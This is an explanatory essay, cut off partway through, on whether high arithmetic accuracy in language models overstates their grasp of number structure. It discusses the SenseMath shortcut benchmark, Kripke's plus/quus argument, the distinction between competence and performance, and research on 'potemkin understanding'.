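# Whether high arithmetic accuracy in language models overstates their understanding of numbers

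## Executing a procedure and seeing the structure of a problem

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, one small unit at a time. Nobody designed them as calculators, but current models answer most ordinary arithmetic questions correctly. Some researchers take this as evidence that the models grasp how numbers work and relate to one another, while others see little more than skill at carrying out procedures.

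*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of language models with two multiplications that illustrate the disagreement, 98 × 14 and 73 × 14. The standard school method uses the same steps for both, and its great merit is that these steps don't depend on the numbers in the question. To find 98 × 14, you multiply 98 by 4 (4 × 8 is 32, so you write 2 and carry 3; 4 × 9 is 36, and the 3 makes 39), which gives 392. Then you multiply 98 by 10 to get 980, and add the two results to get 1,372. For 73 × 14, the same steps give 292 and 730, which add up to 1,022.

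But 98 is only two short of 100, so there is a quicker way:

98 × 14 = (100 − 2) × 14 = 1,400 − 28 = 1,372.

This step rests on the distributive law, which lets a solver multiply the parts of a number separately and then combine the results. The law holds for every number, so it is just as valid for 73:

73 × 14 = (100 − 27) × 14 = 1,400 − 378 = 1,022.

Here, though, applying the law requires calculating 27 × 14, which is about as hard as the original question, so the law is true in both cases but useful only in the other one.

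A shortcut is a method that uses a feature of the particular numbers to avoid most of the standard calculation. Rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200 does not qualify, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, because a multi-digit multiplication remains. Comparing fractions can also involve shortcuts. The standard way to decide whether 10/11 or 11/12 is larger is to cross-multiply and compare 120 with 121. A quicker way is to notice that the fractions fall short of 1 by 1/11 and 1/12, so 11/12 is larger because its gap is smaller. What counts as a shortcut is somewhat debatable. Someone who likes doubling might calculate 73 × 7 = 511 and double it to get 73 × 14, and find that easier than the school method. So when researchers describe 73 × 14 as a problem without a shortcut, they mean that it has none of the kind they are testing.

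Procedural competence is the ability to carry out a calculation method correctly. Someone who reliably gets 98 × 14 = 1,372 and 73 × 14 = 1,022 by the school method, and does as well on other numbers, has it. Structural competence is the ability to see relations among the numbers in a problem and to know which methods they allow and why. For example, it includes seeing that rewriting 98 as 100 − 2 makes the multiplication easier, while rewriting 73 as 100 − 27 does not, because 2 × 14 is trivial and 27 × 14 is not. Number sense, a term from mathematics education, is broader than either and refers to a general understanding of numbers and operations, together with the inclination to use it flexibly.

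### What a correct answer leaves open

Most mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) report accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is correct, regardless of the method used. Both ways of computing 98 × 14 give 1,372, so you can't tell from the answer alone which one a solver used, or whether the solver multiplied at all. For example, the options for 70 × 16 in one multiple-choice question from *SenseMath* are 1,123, 1,119, 1,121 and 1,120. A solver can choose 1,120 without multiplying, because every multiple of 70 ends in 0 and no other option does.

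A solver can also see the structure of a problem and still get the wrong answer. Suppose someone writes 98 × 14 = 1,400 − 28 = 1,382. The subtraction contains a slip, an error in carrying out a rule the solver knows, but the solver plainly saw that 98 is close to 100. A marker who looks only at the final answer would rank this person below someone who correctly multiplied column by column without noticing that.

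To assess more than the final answer, Zhuang and colleagues distinguish three abilities: applying a shortcut, judging when it applies, and constructing a problem that allows it. They order these abilities according to Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to rank tasks by the kind of thinking they require.

Applying a shortcut, such as turning 98 × 14 into 1,400 − 28, can itself be a procedure. A pupil could memorise "for 98, write two noughts after the other number and take away its double" and get 98 × 14, 98 × 23 and 98 × 61 right without knowing why the rule works. The same pupil would not know how to adapt the rule to 97 × 14. Applying a shortcut successfully, especially one that the question has just suggested, is therefore weak evidence of structural competence.

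Applicability judgment means deciding, before solving a problem, whether a shortcut would work on it, as it would for 98 × 14 but not for 73 × 14. This is harder to pass by rote, though a rule such as "say yes to anything within three of a hundred" would often give the right answer. Constructing a problem reverses the task by requiring numbers that suit the shortcut. Here, one factor must be so close to a round number that multiplying by the difference is easy. For example, 297 × 46 works because it equals 13,800 − 138, but 273 × 46 would leave 27 × 46 to work out.

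Using a shortcut without a hint depends on inclination as well as ability. Someone who multiplies 98 by 14 in columns may know the quicker way and not bother to use it.

### Where the distinction comes from

Mathematics educators were debating procedures and understanding long before language models existed. They usually cite Hiebert and Lefevre, who distinguish conceptual from procedural knowledge in the opening chapter of a 1986 book edited by James Hiebert. The distinction draws on older ones, including the philosophical contrast between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, but Hiebert and Lefevre do not equate it with any of them. *Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge* (Star and Stylianides, 2013) quotes their widely repeated definitions. Conceptual knowledge is "knowledge that is rich in relationships", a network in which the links matter as much as the separate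 facts. Procedural knowledge has two parts: familiarity with the symbols and the conventions for arranging them, and rules for solving problems. By these definitions, working down the columns of 98 × 14 without error is procedural, while knowing that the 1 in 14 stands for ten, so the second row must be 980 and not 98, is conceptual.

In work from the same year, Gelman and Meck contrasted "procedural competence", the performance of procedures, with "conceptual competence", the knowledge of principles (as reported in Haapasalo and Kadijevich, 2000).

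Star and Stylianides argue that the distinction between conceptual and procedural knowledge confuses what a person knows with how well they know it, which matters for anyone who wants to test the distinction. Many education researchers use "conceptual" for deep knowledge and "procedural" for shallow knowledge, while psychologists more often use the words for knowledge of principles and knowledge of methods. But a person can know a method deeply, including when to stop using it, and can know a principle only well enough to recite it.

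Their examples show how hard it is to tell which kind of knowledge a test question measures. In one well-known study, psychologists counted a correct answer to 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ as a sign of procedural knowledge. But a child can get the 9 either by adding up to 12 and taking away 3, or by noticing the 3 on both sides and adding only 4 and 5. In another task, trainee teachers had to turn a pupil's method for finding a fraction between two others into a general rule. (The rule is to add the numerators and add the denominators: between 1/2 and 2/3 lies 3/5.) A trainee might work the rule out or remember it, and Star and Stylianides note that a short written reply may not reveal which. The same uncertainty applies to a language model, since its training text may contain the rule many times.

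Structural competence is narrower than conceptual knowledge, which includes knowing what an equals sign means or what a fraction is. Structural competence concerns only the relations among the numbers in a problem and the methods those relations allow or rule out. A solver can notice that 98 is close to 100, for example, without having to explain equals signs or fractions. This narrowness makes structural competence easier to test, because a researcher can change 98 to 73 and leave the rest of the question alone. It also limits what a poor result can show, since a model that doesn't notice that 98 is close to 100 may still know what multiplication is.

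Number sense is broader than structural competence. In *Number sense in school mathematics*, McIntosh, Reys and colleagues (1997) define it as a general understanding of number and operations along with the "ability and inclination" to use that understanding flexibly. The monograph reprints a 1992 framework by McIntosh, Reys and Reys that covers the size of numbers, familiar reference points, the effect of each operation, the reasonableness of results and the choice of an efficient strategy. A later list of theirs also includes everyday measurement, with a question about the likely weight of a man 180 cm tall. Structural competence falls mostly under one part of that list, the use of equivalent expressions, where their example is the distributive law applied to 7 × 52 (350 + 14).

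In one of their questions for 14-year-olds, which resembles the 98 × 14 example, students are told that 93 × 134 is 12,462 and have to find how much larger 93 × 135 is. The answer is 93, because the second product contains one more 93. A student could instead calculate 93 × 135 and subtract, but the test gave students thirty seconds per question, told them to work in their heads and let them write only the answer. McIntosh and colleagues had also interviewed students about early versions of the questions and dropped those that a student could answer correctly without showing understanding. These precautions suit people, because they are slow at long multiplication. They do much less to rule out calculation by a system that multiplies three-digit numbers easily, so its correct answers may not show structural competence.

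Psychologists use "number sense" differently, to mean the rough feel for quantity that humans have from infancy. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, builds on that tradition and divides a model's numeracy into representing numbers faithfully, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% count as the same value, and executing procedures faithfully. Neither amounts to structural competence, because a model could place 98 correctly between 97 and 99 and multiply it without error, yet never use the fact that it is close to 100 to simplify the calculation.

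### How a language model reads and writes numbers

A language model receives 98 × 14 as tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes, rather than as two quantities. Software splits the text into these tokens, which may hold one digit or several, depending on the model. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that Qwen models and early versions of Llama give every digit its own token. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

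Longer numbers then have to be split, and the direction of the split matters. Splitting 1372 from the left gives 137 and 2, while splitting it from the right gives 1 and 372. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that grouping from the right fits the way carrying works. In the last step of the school method, 392 + 980 = 1,372, splitting from the left means that the token 392 stands for 392 ones but the token 137 in the answer stands for 137 tens, so the tokens don't line up by place value. Dutulescu and colleagues cite experiments in which reversing the direction, or splitting numbers into single digits, improved arithmetic.

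The model writes its answer from left to right, one token at a time, and processes everything so far before each new token. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that addition and multiplication are often easier from right to left. In 392 + 980, the second digit of the answer is 3 only because the tens column carries a 1, so a model that writes digit by digit has to allow for that carry before it has written the tens digit. Token size also changes what the model has to compute at each step, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) shows with 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce all of 578 in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network), while a model with one-digit tokens needs only the 5 in that pass and can work out the 7 and the 8 in later ones.

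A model that answers 98 × 14 directly has to hold any intermediate results inside the network. It can instead write first that 98 × 4 is 392 and 98 × 10 is 980, then read those results as it continues. Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, instructs a model to write out its reasoning in this way before answering. Reasoning models write long intermediate working before they answer as a result of their training. Much of the arithmetic happens in this working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine kinds of numerical task and found that the models relied strongly on long chains of reasoning to solve calculations.

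Written working also lets researchers see whether a model presents its solution as 392 + 980 or as 1,400 − 28, which the answer alone doesn't show. It is good but imperfect evidence of method, since Zhuang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's written explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

Many systems can also pass a calculation to an outside tool. The model writes an expression for a calculator, or a few lines of code, and reads back the result. The tool calculates 1,372, and the model only has to set up the problem correctly. Zhuang and colleagues accept that this is often a sensible way to get an answer, and they do not argue that models should always use shortcuts. They leave tools out of their test because they are interested in teaching, where a pupil needs to learn when the trick with 100 works and when it wastes time.

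## Three answers to whether accuracy overstates understanding

Researchers who agree on how often a model answers correctly, and on which tests it fails, can still disagree about whether it understands numbers. Some conclude that accuracy overstates understanding. Others attribute the failures to habitual methods, unclear questions and slips, which nobody would count against a person's understanding. A third group thinks that explaining a rule, carrying it out and knowing when to use it are separate abilities in a language model. If so, no single score could measure the model's understanding.

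### Accuracy overstates understanding

Zhuang and colleagues call skill at carrying out shortcuts "procedural" and contrast it with a "declarative" understanding of when a shortcut works and why. Their case that accuracy misses this understanding comes down to four premises:

1. Understanding numbers includes knowing when a shortcut applies and why, as well as how to carry it out.
2. A model with that knowledge would reliably pick out the problems that suit a shortcut, and make up new ones, in a test that called for it. *(Disputed.)*
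3. Models that carry out shortcuts well often do neither.
4. Accuracy gives credit only for reaching the right answer.

Conclusion: a model can score well without this understanding, so accuracy may overstate it.

The evidence Zhuang and colleagues give for a lack of understanding is that models misjudge where shortcuts work and construct problems that don't allow them. They also measured whether models use shortcuts without a hint, but their argument doesn't depend on that. A model that starts using shortcuts as soon as the prompt encourages them already had the ability, which they call "latent". Opponents reply that a model might distinguish 98, which suits the shortcut, from 73, which does not, yet answer wrongly because the question was vague.

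In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) test language models on adding two whole numbers. They define rules as "generalizable algorithms that apply consistently across all valid inputs". In their sense, a system truly grasps a rule only if it still performs well and respects the operation's mathematical properties under conditions it has not met before.

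Adding 392 and 980 in columns shows what this involves. In 980 + 392, each column contains the same two digits in the opposite order, so the same steps lead to 1,372 again. Replacing the digits with other symbols, such as Y for every 7, shouldn't matter either, because the rule depends on the order of the digits in counting and not on their shapes. Longer numbers have more columns in which something can go wrong. Accuracy could therefore stay level as the numbers grow, as it would for a perfect calculator, or fall, as it would for a person, but it shouldn't recover after falling. Yan and colleagues turn these expectations into a test of whether a system follows a rule:

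1. Grasping addition means having a rule that works in the same way for every pair of whole numbers.
2. A system that applies such a rule gets A + B right whenever it gets B + A right, adds as well in new symbols as in familiar digits, and never becomes more accurate as the numbers get longer. *(Disputed.)*
3. Language models that answer most ordinary additions correctly fall short on all three counts.

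Conclusion: these models reproduce familiar patterns of digits instead of applying the rule, and their accuracy overstates their grasp of addition.

The second premise describes a system that never slips and has nothing to do except add. Someone who had just learned a code in which Y stands for 7 would add more slowly and less accurately because they had to keep looking it up, but that wouldn't show they had never understood addition. Tokenization could also explain some uneven results. If each token holds up to three digits, a nine-digit number fills three tokens, while an eight-digit number leaves one token short. A model might therefore do better on the nine-digit number even if it used the same rule for both.

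Errors that appear when the two numbers are swapped are harder to attribute to a more difficult task, because there is no code to learn and the numbers are no longer than before. A model could still get 980 + 392 wrong and 392 + 980 right by chance, so Yan and colleagues asked models many of the questions ten times and looked for pairs that a model kept getting wrong in only one order.

#### Plus and quus

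In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) doubt that any number of correct answers could show that a model has learned addition. They adapt an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules.

Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that, for all your past sums show, the word "plus" has always meant a different operation, quus, and that the answer should be 5. Quus works like this:

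x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, if either of them is 57 or more.

Quus gives the same answers as addition for 20 and 30 (50) and for 56 and 56 (112), but for 68 and 57 it gives 5. Every sum you have done fits both, so your record doesn't determine which one you meant. Saying that you intended to carry on in the same way doesn't help, because someone who meant quus would also be carrying on in the same way by answering 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks only what fact about you makes "plus" mean addition. Ruling out quus wouldn't be enough to answer this, since you could replace 57 with any limit you haven't yet passed, or 5 with any other number, and get another rival to addition.

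Barman and colleagues treat a model's training examples as the counterpart of your past sums. Suppose that a model has answered every test question correctly on numbers of up to twenty digits. An operation that matches addition up to twenty digits and then breaks down would fit all of those results. Testing the model on twenty-one digits could rule out that operation, but not one that breaks down at twenty-two. People don't in fact start answering 5 when they reach 57. Barman and colleagues found, however, that models trained on numbers up to a certain length became much less accurate just beyond it, which looks more like quus than like addition. Their reasoning runs:

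1. A system that has grasped addition follows a rule that settles the answer for every pair of numbers, however large.
2. Any finite record of correct answers fits addition and also fits endlessly many rivals such as quus.
3. Training examples and benchmark results together make up a finite record.
4. Nothing else about the system or its surroundings shows that its rule is addition. *(Disputed.)*

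Conclusion: high accuracy does not by itself show that a model has grasped addition.

Most replies try to supply the missing fact. Some philosophers appeal to dispositions and say that what you meant by "plus" depends on what you would have answered, even to questions nobody had yet asked. This seems to suit language models, because a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fix how likely it is to give each possible answer to 68 + 57 before anyone types the question. Barman and colleagues respond that the sceptic can ask how you know the disposition is for plus and not for quus. Dispositions also include slips. Someone who forgets to carry in one sum out of fifty still means addition, so this reply needs a way to separate the rule from mistakes in applying it.

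Another reply appeals to inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples. A learner that prefers simple rules would choose addition over quus, which needs an extra clause about 57. Barman and colleagues accept that a bias can help, and when they gave a model extra information about which digits line up, it did better on longer numbers. They think this supports their argument, because the added structure, not the examples, determined how the model continued. They are also not persuaded by proofs that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. Such proofs don't show that training has produced the procedure for addition.

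A related idea, learning in the limit, is that a learner can revise its guess as examples arrive and eventually settle on the right rule. For example, if you assume that every number in a list is positive until you meet one that isn't, you will change your mind at most once. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes that words such as "positive" keep the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic doubts.

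Kripke's own answer appeals to shared practice. The answer 125 is correct because other speakers would accept it and would correct you if you said 5. Barman and colleagues think this appeal helps people more than models, since other people keep correcting a speaker's mistakes, while a test compares a model's answers with a fixed set of past judgments. They add that a community can settle which answer is right without explaining what ability produced it.

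Kripke aimed the plus and quus argument at people, so it can't show on its own that a model understands less than a pupil with the same marks. Its conclusion is also weaker than the claim that accuracy overstates understanding, because a model may have grasped addition even if a test can't prove it. The stronger claim needs evidence that models depart from addition, such as the sudden loss of accuracy on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that follows the rule could do worse on long numbers because of limited memory or precision, though they would expect a gradual decline. They also concede that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent a long number from the ability to add it.

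### The failures show defaults, unclear questions and slips

People make mistakes in subjects they understand. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but slipped. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" for what a speaker knows and "performance" for what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Limited memory can also hide competence, as when someone who knows English grammar loses track of a long sentence with several nested clauses. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks competence in the language.

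Procedural and structural competence are both competences in Chomsky's sense, while a test score records performance. Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, and the philosophers who have since extended the distinction to language models were not replying to the arithmetic tests of Zhuang, Yan or Barman. Applied to those tests, their reasoning gives this argument:

1. A failure shows missing understanding only if a system with that understanding would have succeeded in the same circumstances.
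2. A system that understands numbers may still use the standard method by default, interpret a vague question differently from its author, or slip.
3. The failures that researchers report in language models are of these kinds. *(Disputed.)*

Conclusion: those failures do not show that accuracy overstates understanding.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that separates what a model can do from what it does by default. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. By this definition, multiplying 98 by 14 in columns doesn't show that a model can't find a shortcut, because it wasn't trying to find one. Researchers would have to test it with a prompt that asks for a shortcut.

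Using the standard method by default can also be sensible. Suppose one multiplication in ten has a factor close to a round number, looking for such a factor takes one step, and finding it saves five. Over ten problems, a solver who always looks uses ten steps to save five. Looking makes more sense if convenient numbers are common or the standard method is long and error-prone. For a solver who multiplies reliably, though, ignoring that 98 is close to 100 may be a sound judgment about effort.

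Questions can also be unclear. To test applicability judgment, Zhuang and colleagues asked models whether they could solve a problem much faster "using mental math or a clever observation". One of their example control items, which are supposed to have no effective shortcut, is 47 × 40. Many people would do this in their heads by multiplying 47 by 4 to get 188, then adding a zero. A model that answered yes would be marked wrong, even though yes is correct if the question is read in its ordinary sense.

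Harding and Sharadin discuss this kind of mismatch as a matter of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They imagine testing whether a man can spot forged Ming vases by showing him only Yuan vases. His results would be evidence of his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough. Similarly, a question about cleverness and speed is a good test of structural competence only if the same things count as shortcuts for the model and the researcher.

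Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe several ways a test can hide a model's abilities. One is to add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. They cite grammar experiments by Hu and Frank, in which models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model could likewise be sensitive to the difference between 98 and 73 but answer questions about it poorly.

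A similar dispute concerns puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?". Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without an outside tool. A similar defense could apply to models that fail at addition written in unfamiliar symbols.

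A test can also leave a model too little room to compute. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can write out its working, just as a student may need pen and paper. Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. After a network had formed a general method, the answers it had memorised earlier still worsened its results on new sums until further training removed those memorised answers.

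Ordinary instability is a simpler explanation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed question as an observation, not a diagnosis, because random variation, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer could have caused the failure. It also defines a capability as a stable pattern across many similar questions. If a model fails repeatedly on such questions, and the wording and marking are sound, chance is no longer a good explanation.

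Comparisons with people can also be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, which Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013, of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For instance, it would be unfair to mark a model down for multiplying 98 by 14 in columns if most adults do the same.

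Millière and Rathkopf also object to the assumption that a method has to resemble a human one to count as real competence. They compare a model that has learned a general but unfamiliar method of addition with one that looks up answers in a huge table of memorised sums. They argue that only the first can add, because only it can handle new numbers, even if people add differently. This objection has some force against a test built around shortcuts that people find convenient, but much less against Yan and Barman, who test whether a model's method is general. That is the standard Millière and Rathkopf themselves propose.

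Researchers who think accuracy overstates understanding deny that all these failures are defaults, misreadings or slips. If a model adds two numbers correctly in one order but keeps failing in the other, it isn't following a default, and the question isn't ambiguous. These researchers can also use Millière and Rathkopf's criterion for extra demands, which must lower performance and be independent of the ability being tested. Counting letters is independent of analogy, but knowing when a shortcut applies is part of number sense as educators define it, so a model that misjudges this on a clearly worded question has failed at the ability being tested.

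Appealing to hidden competence can also become an excuse that no result could refute. Firestone's examples suggest how to avoid this. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them objects that appeared to float, they stared for longer, as if surprised. Their clumsiness had concealed what they knew. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. In both cases, researchers removed the suspected obstacle and tested again. They can do the same with language models by defining the shortcut precisely, supplying a few examples or allowing written working, and then checking whether the failure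 remains.

### The abilities come apart in both directions

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) opens with an example about decimals. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered that 9.11 was larger and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the correct result is −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Its example compared 9.90 with 9.11, and it got the comparison right.

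Zhang calls this comprehension without competence and defines both terms by behaviour. A model shows comprehension if it explains a procedure well enough that an observer would credit it with understanding, and competence if it carries out the procedure reliably. "Competence" here is close to procedural competence, and almost the opposite of the hidden knowledge Chomsky meant by the word. A linguist might say that the model had the competence to compare decimals, as its explanation showed, but failed in performance.

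Zhang rejects that description because he thinks explaining and calculating depend on separate pathways in the network. His explanation has three parts. First, a model learns what "9.11" means from all the contexts in which it appears, including dates and software versions (where 9.11 usually does come after 9.9), so the meaning it needs for arithmetic is never quite separate from the others. Second, the layers that produce new values can then only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns. Third, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token in any text, it learns explanations of a method and examples of its use as different kinds of text, and nothing makes the explanations guide the calculations. Zhang compares the result to a split brain and contrasts it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of living things, in which competence usually comes before comprehension.

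The contrast between the model's explanation and its answer doesn't establish the whole theory. Zhang studied models without tools or long written reasoning, mainly from the Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4 families, which newer models have since overtaken. He considers writing out the steps a workaround and expects reasoning models to have similar limits, though he leaves that for others to test. Someone impressed by the pen-and-paper example would reply that a person can understand multiplication and still need paper to do it.

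*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that works for people might not work for models. A teacher can judge whether a pupil understands a topic from a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose pupils only ever add correctly, forget to carry, or write down the full total of each column. The single question 27 + 35 is then enough to identify the pupils who can add, because the three methods give 62, 52 and 512.

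Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In their formal definition, an interpretation f of a concept is a function that maps each statement, such as "27 + 35 = 62", to 1 if it counts as valid under that interpretation and to 0 otherwise. Let c be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of statements such that the only f in H that agrees with c on all of S is c itself. This guarantee covers only interpretations in H. If a model can hold interpretations that no person would, it can agree with c on S and differ from it elsewhere. Quus, for example, also gives 62 for 27 and 35.

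Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. It follows that a test designed for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Kripke's argument makes the choice between plus and quus a puzzle even for people, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people don't make mistakes like quus and ask whether models do.

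To find out, they had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then recognise examples of them, produce new ones and edit existing ones. In one case GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they got about 40% of the producing and editing tasks wrong. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, where guessing would get half wrong.

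None of these concepts was arithmetical, so the results support the general idea more than any claim about numbers. A definition may also be too easy a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a pupil use the quadratic formula before deciding that the pupil understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct uses, which improved the predictions only modestly. People might also fail the same tasks. The researchers respond with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but scores from a comparable group of people would have been more convincing.

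They also checked whether models hold a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ideas. A model first produced an example or non-example of the concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, hardly ever did.

If abilities that usually go together in people can separate in models, the case against any single score is this:

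1. In people, explaining a rule, carrying it out and knowing when it applies tend to go together, so a test of one tells you something about the others.
2. In language models these abilities are separate: a model may explain a rule that it can't carry out reliably, or carry out a method without knowing when it applies. *(Disputed.)*
3. When abilities are separate, a high score for one may accompany a low score for another.

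Conclusion: no single score measures understanding, and accuracy can overstate one part of it while understating another.

On this view, a marker who saw only the wrong answer about 9.11 in Zhang's example would underestimate the model's ability to explain decimals, while one who saw only the correct products in Zhuang and colleagues' would overestimate its ability to judge when a shortcut applies. But the first premise is only roughly true. Zhuang and colleagues cite research in which people became fluent with procedures before they understood the concepts, so the separation may be a matter of degree.

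Those who stress the distinction between competence and performance deny that the abilities are separate. They would say that a model that explains decimals correctly and then gets a comparison wrong has one body of knowledge and sometimes fails to use it. They also object to the formal definition of potemkin understanding because it counts any departure from the correct interpretation as a misunderstanding. This leaves no room for slips, so the person who said "I swimmed" would be counted as not understanding the past tense.

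Researchers who think that accuracy overstates understanding can accept the separation and still disagree with the conclusion. If understanding numbers mainly means knowing which methods work and why, then accuracy overstates it whenever a model calculates well but judges methods badly, even if the model also explains decimals well. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "understanding" should cover, which no experiment can settle.

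### Factual questions on which the answers differ

Experiments can help with the rest of the dispute, because the three answers lead to different expectations about what models do:

- **Does a general hint to calculate easily bring out shortcuts that a model doesn't use otherwise?** If it does, the model was following a default. If the model can't find a shortcut even when the prompt makes that the task, it probably lacks the ability.
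- **Do models still misjudge when a shortcut applies if the question defines the shortcut clearly?** Errors that disappear with better wording were misunderstandings of the question. Errors that remain are evidence of weak structural competence.
- **Do people who calculate accurately use shortcuts and judge them well?** If many do not, a similar gap in models is no sign of a peculiarly artificial kind of failure, though it could still mean that accuracy overstates understanding in both.
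- **Do errors after a change of order, notation or length follow a stable pattern, and do they persist once researchers remove extra demands such as learning a code?** Slips should be scattered, and errors due to an extra demand should shrink along with it. Errors that survive both checks suggest that the model has not learned a general rule.
- **What computation inside the network produces the answer?** A general method would count as competence even if no person would use it, while a collection of narrow tricks would support the claim that accuracy overstates understanding. Zhang's account requires separate pathways for explaining a method and carrying it out.
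- **Do calculating, explaining and judging improve together as models become stronger or receive different training?** If training on one regularly improves the others, they are not as separate as Zhang suggests. If accuracy rises while judgment stays poor, accuracy becomes a worse guide to understanding as models improve.

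## Whether models use a shortcut without being told to

A model that works out 98 × 14 in columns may do so only by default. To test this, Zhuang and colleagues gave five models the same questions with different instructions, including a general hint to calculate easily.

### How the test works

*SenseMath* contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of shortcut. Each kind has fifty question templates, and each template is used with numbers of two, four, eight and sixteen digits. Each length has three versions: a strong item, whose numbers allow a clean shortcut; a weak item, where the shortcut is only partly helpful; and a control item, which allows no shortcut of the intended kind.

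One kind of shortcut is cancellation. For two-digit numbers, an example of a strong item is 71 + 28 − 27, where 28 − 27 is 1, so the answer is 72. The control item is 71 + 28 − 118, where no two numbers nearly cancel, so the solver has to add 71 and 28 to get 99, then subtract 118, which gives −19. Other shortcuts include using a nearby round number, comparing fractions with a reference point such as 1/2, and ruling out options that can't be right.

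The two cancellation questions have the same wording and operations, so if a model does better on 71 + 28 − 27, the difference must come from the numbers rather than from reading the question or knowing the symbols. However, the control item also has a three-digit number and a negative answer, and either could make it harder for a model that never looks for shortcuts.

A computer program generated the questions and calculated the answers exactly. In most arithmetic questions, the wrong options end in the same digits as the right one, so a solver can't pick the answer by its last digit. The numbers in control items must not be multiples of ten or close to a round number.

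Some of the published examples break these rules. The control item 47 × 40 contains a multiple of ten. Another control item, 33 × 87, is supposed to leave no way to rule out options, but all three wrong options (2,973, 3,031 and 3,187) are larger than 33 × 90, which is 2,970, so a solver can choose 2,871 without working out the product. The listed shortcut for the strong item 23 + 22 = __ + 18 is to calculate 23 + 22 − 18, which is the ordinary method.

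These examples may be unrepresentative. A simple program written for the study, which applied only the intended shortcuts and did no exact arithmetic, answered at least 70% of the strong items correctly. It answered about 25% of the control items correctly, the rate expected from guessing among four options. So the control items generally block the intended shortcut, though a solver may still have other quick methods.

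The researchers tested each model with three prompts. The first was an ordinary step-by-step prompt. In the number-sense prompt, they told the model to use "only easy calculations", rely on intuition, number sense and estimation, and keep its reasoning brief, but they did not name a particular shortcut. In the strict prompt, they forbade estimation, rounding and shortcuts, and told the model to show every calculation digit by digit.

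The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are both small, and three that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (The 8B models have about eight billion parameters.) All five are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so each model gave one answer to each question under each prompt.

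### How often the models used shortcuts

GPT-4.1-mini classified each of thousands of solutions as using a shortcut or not. The shortcut usage rate is the share it classified as using one. On four-digit strong items, the rate was 20–39% under the step-by-step prompt and 68–86% under the number-sense prompt. It was at most 9% under the strict prompt, so the models largely followed the instruction to avoid shortcuts.

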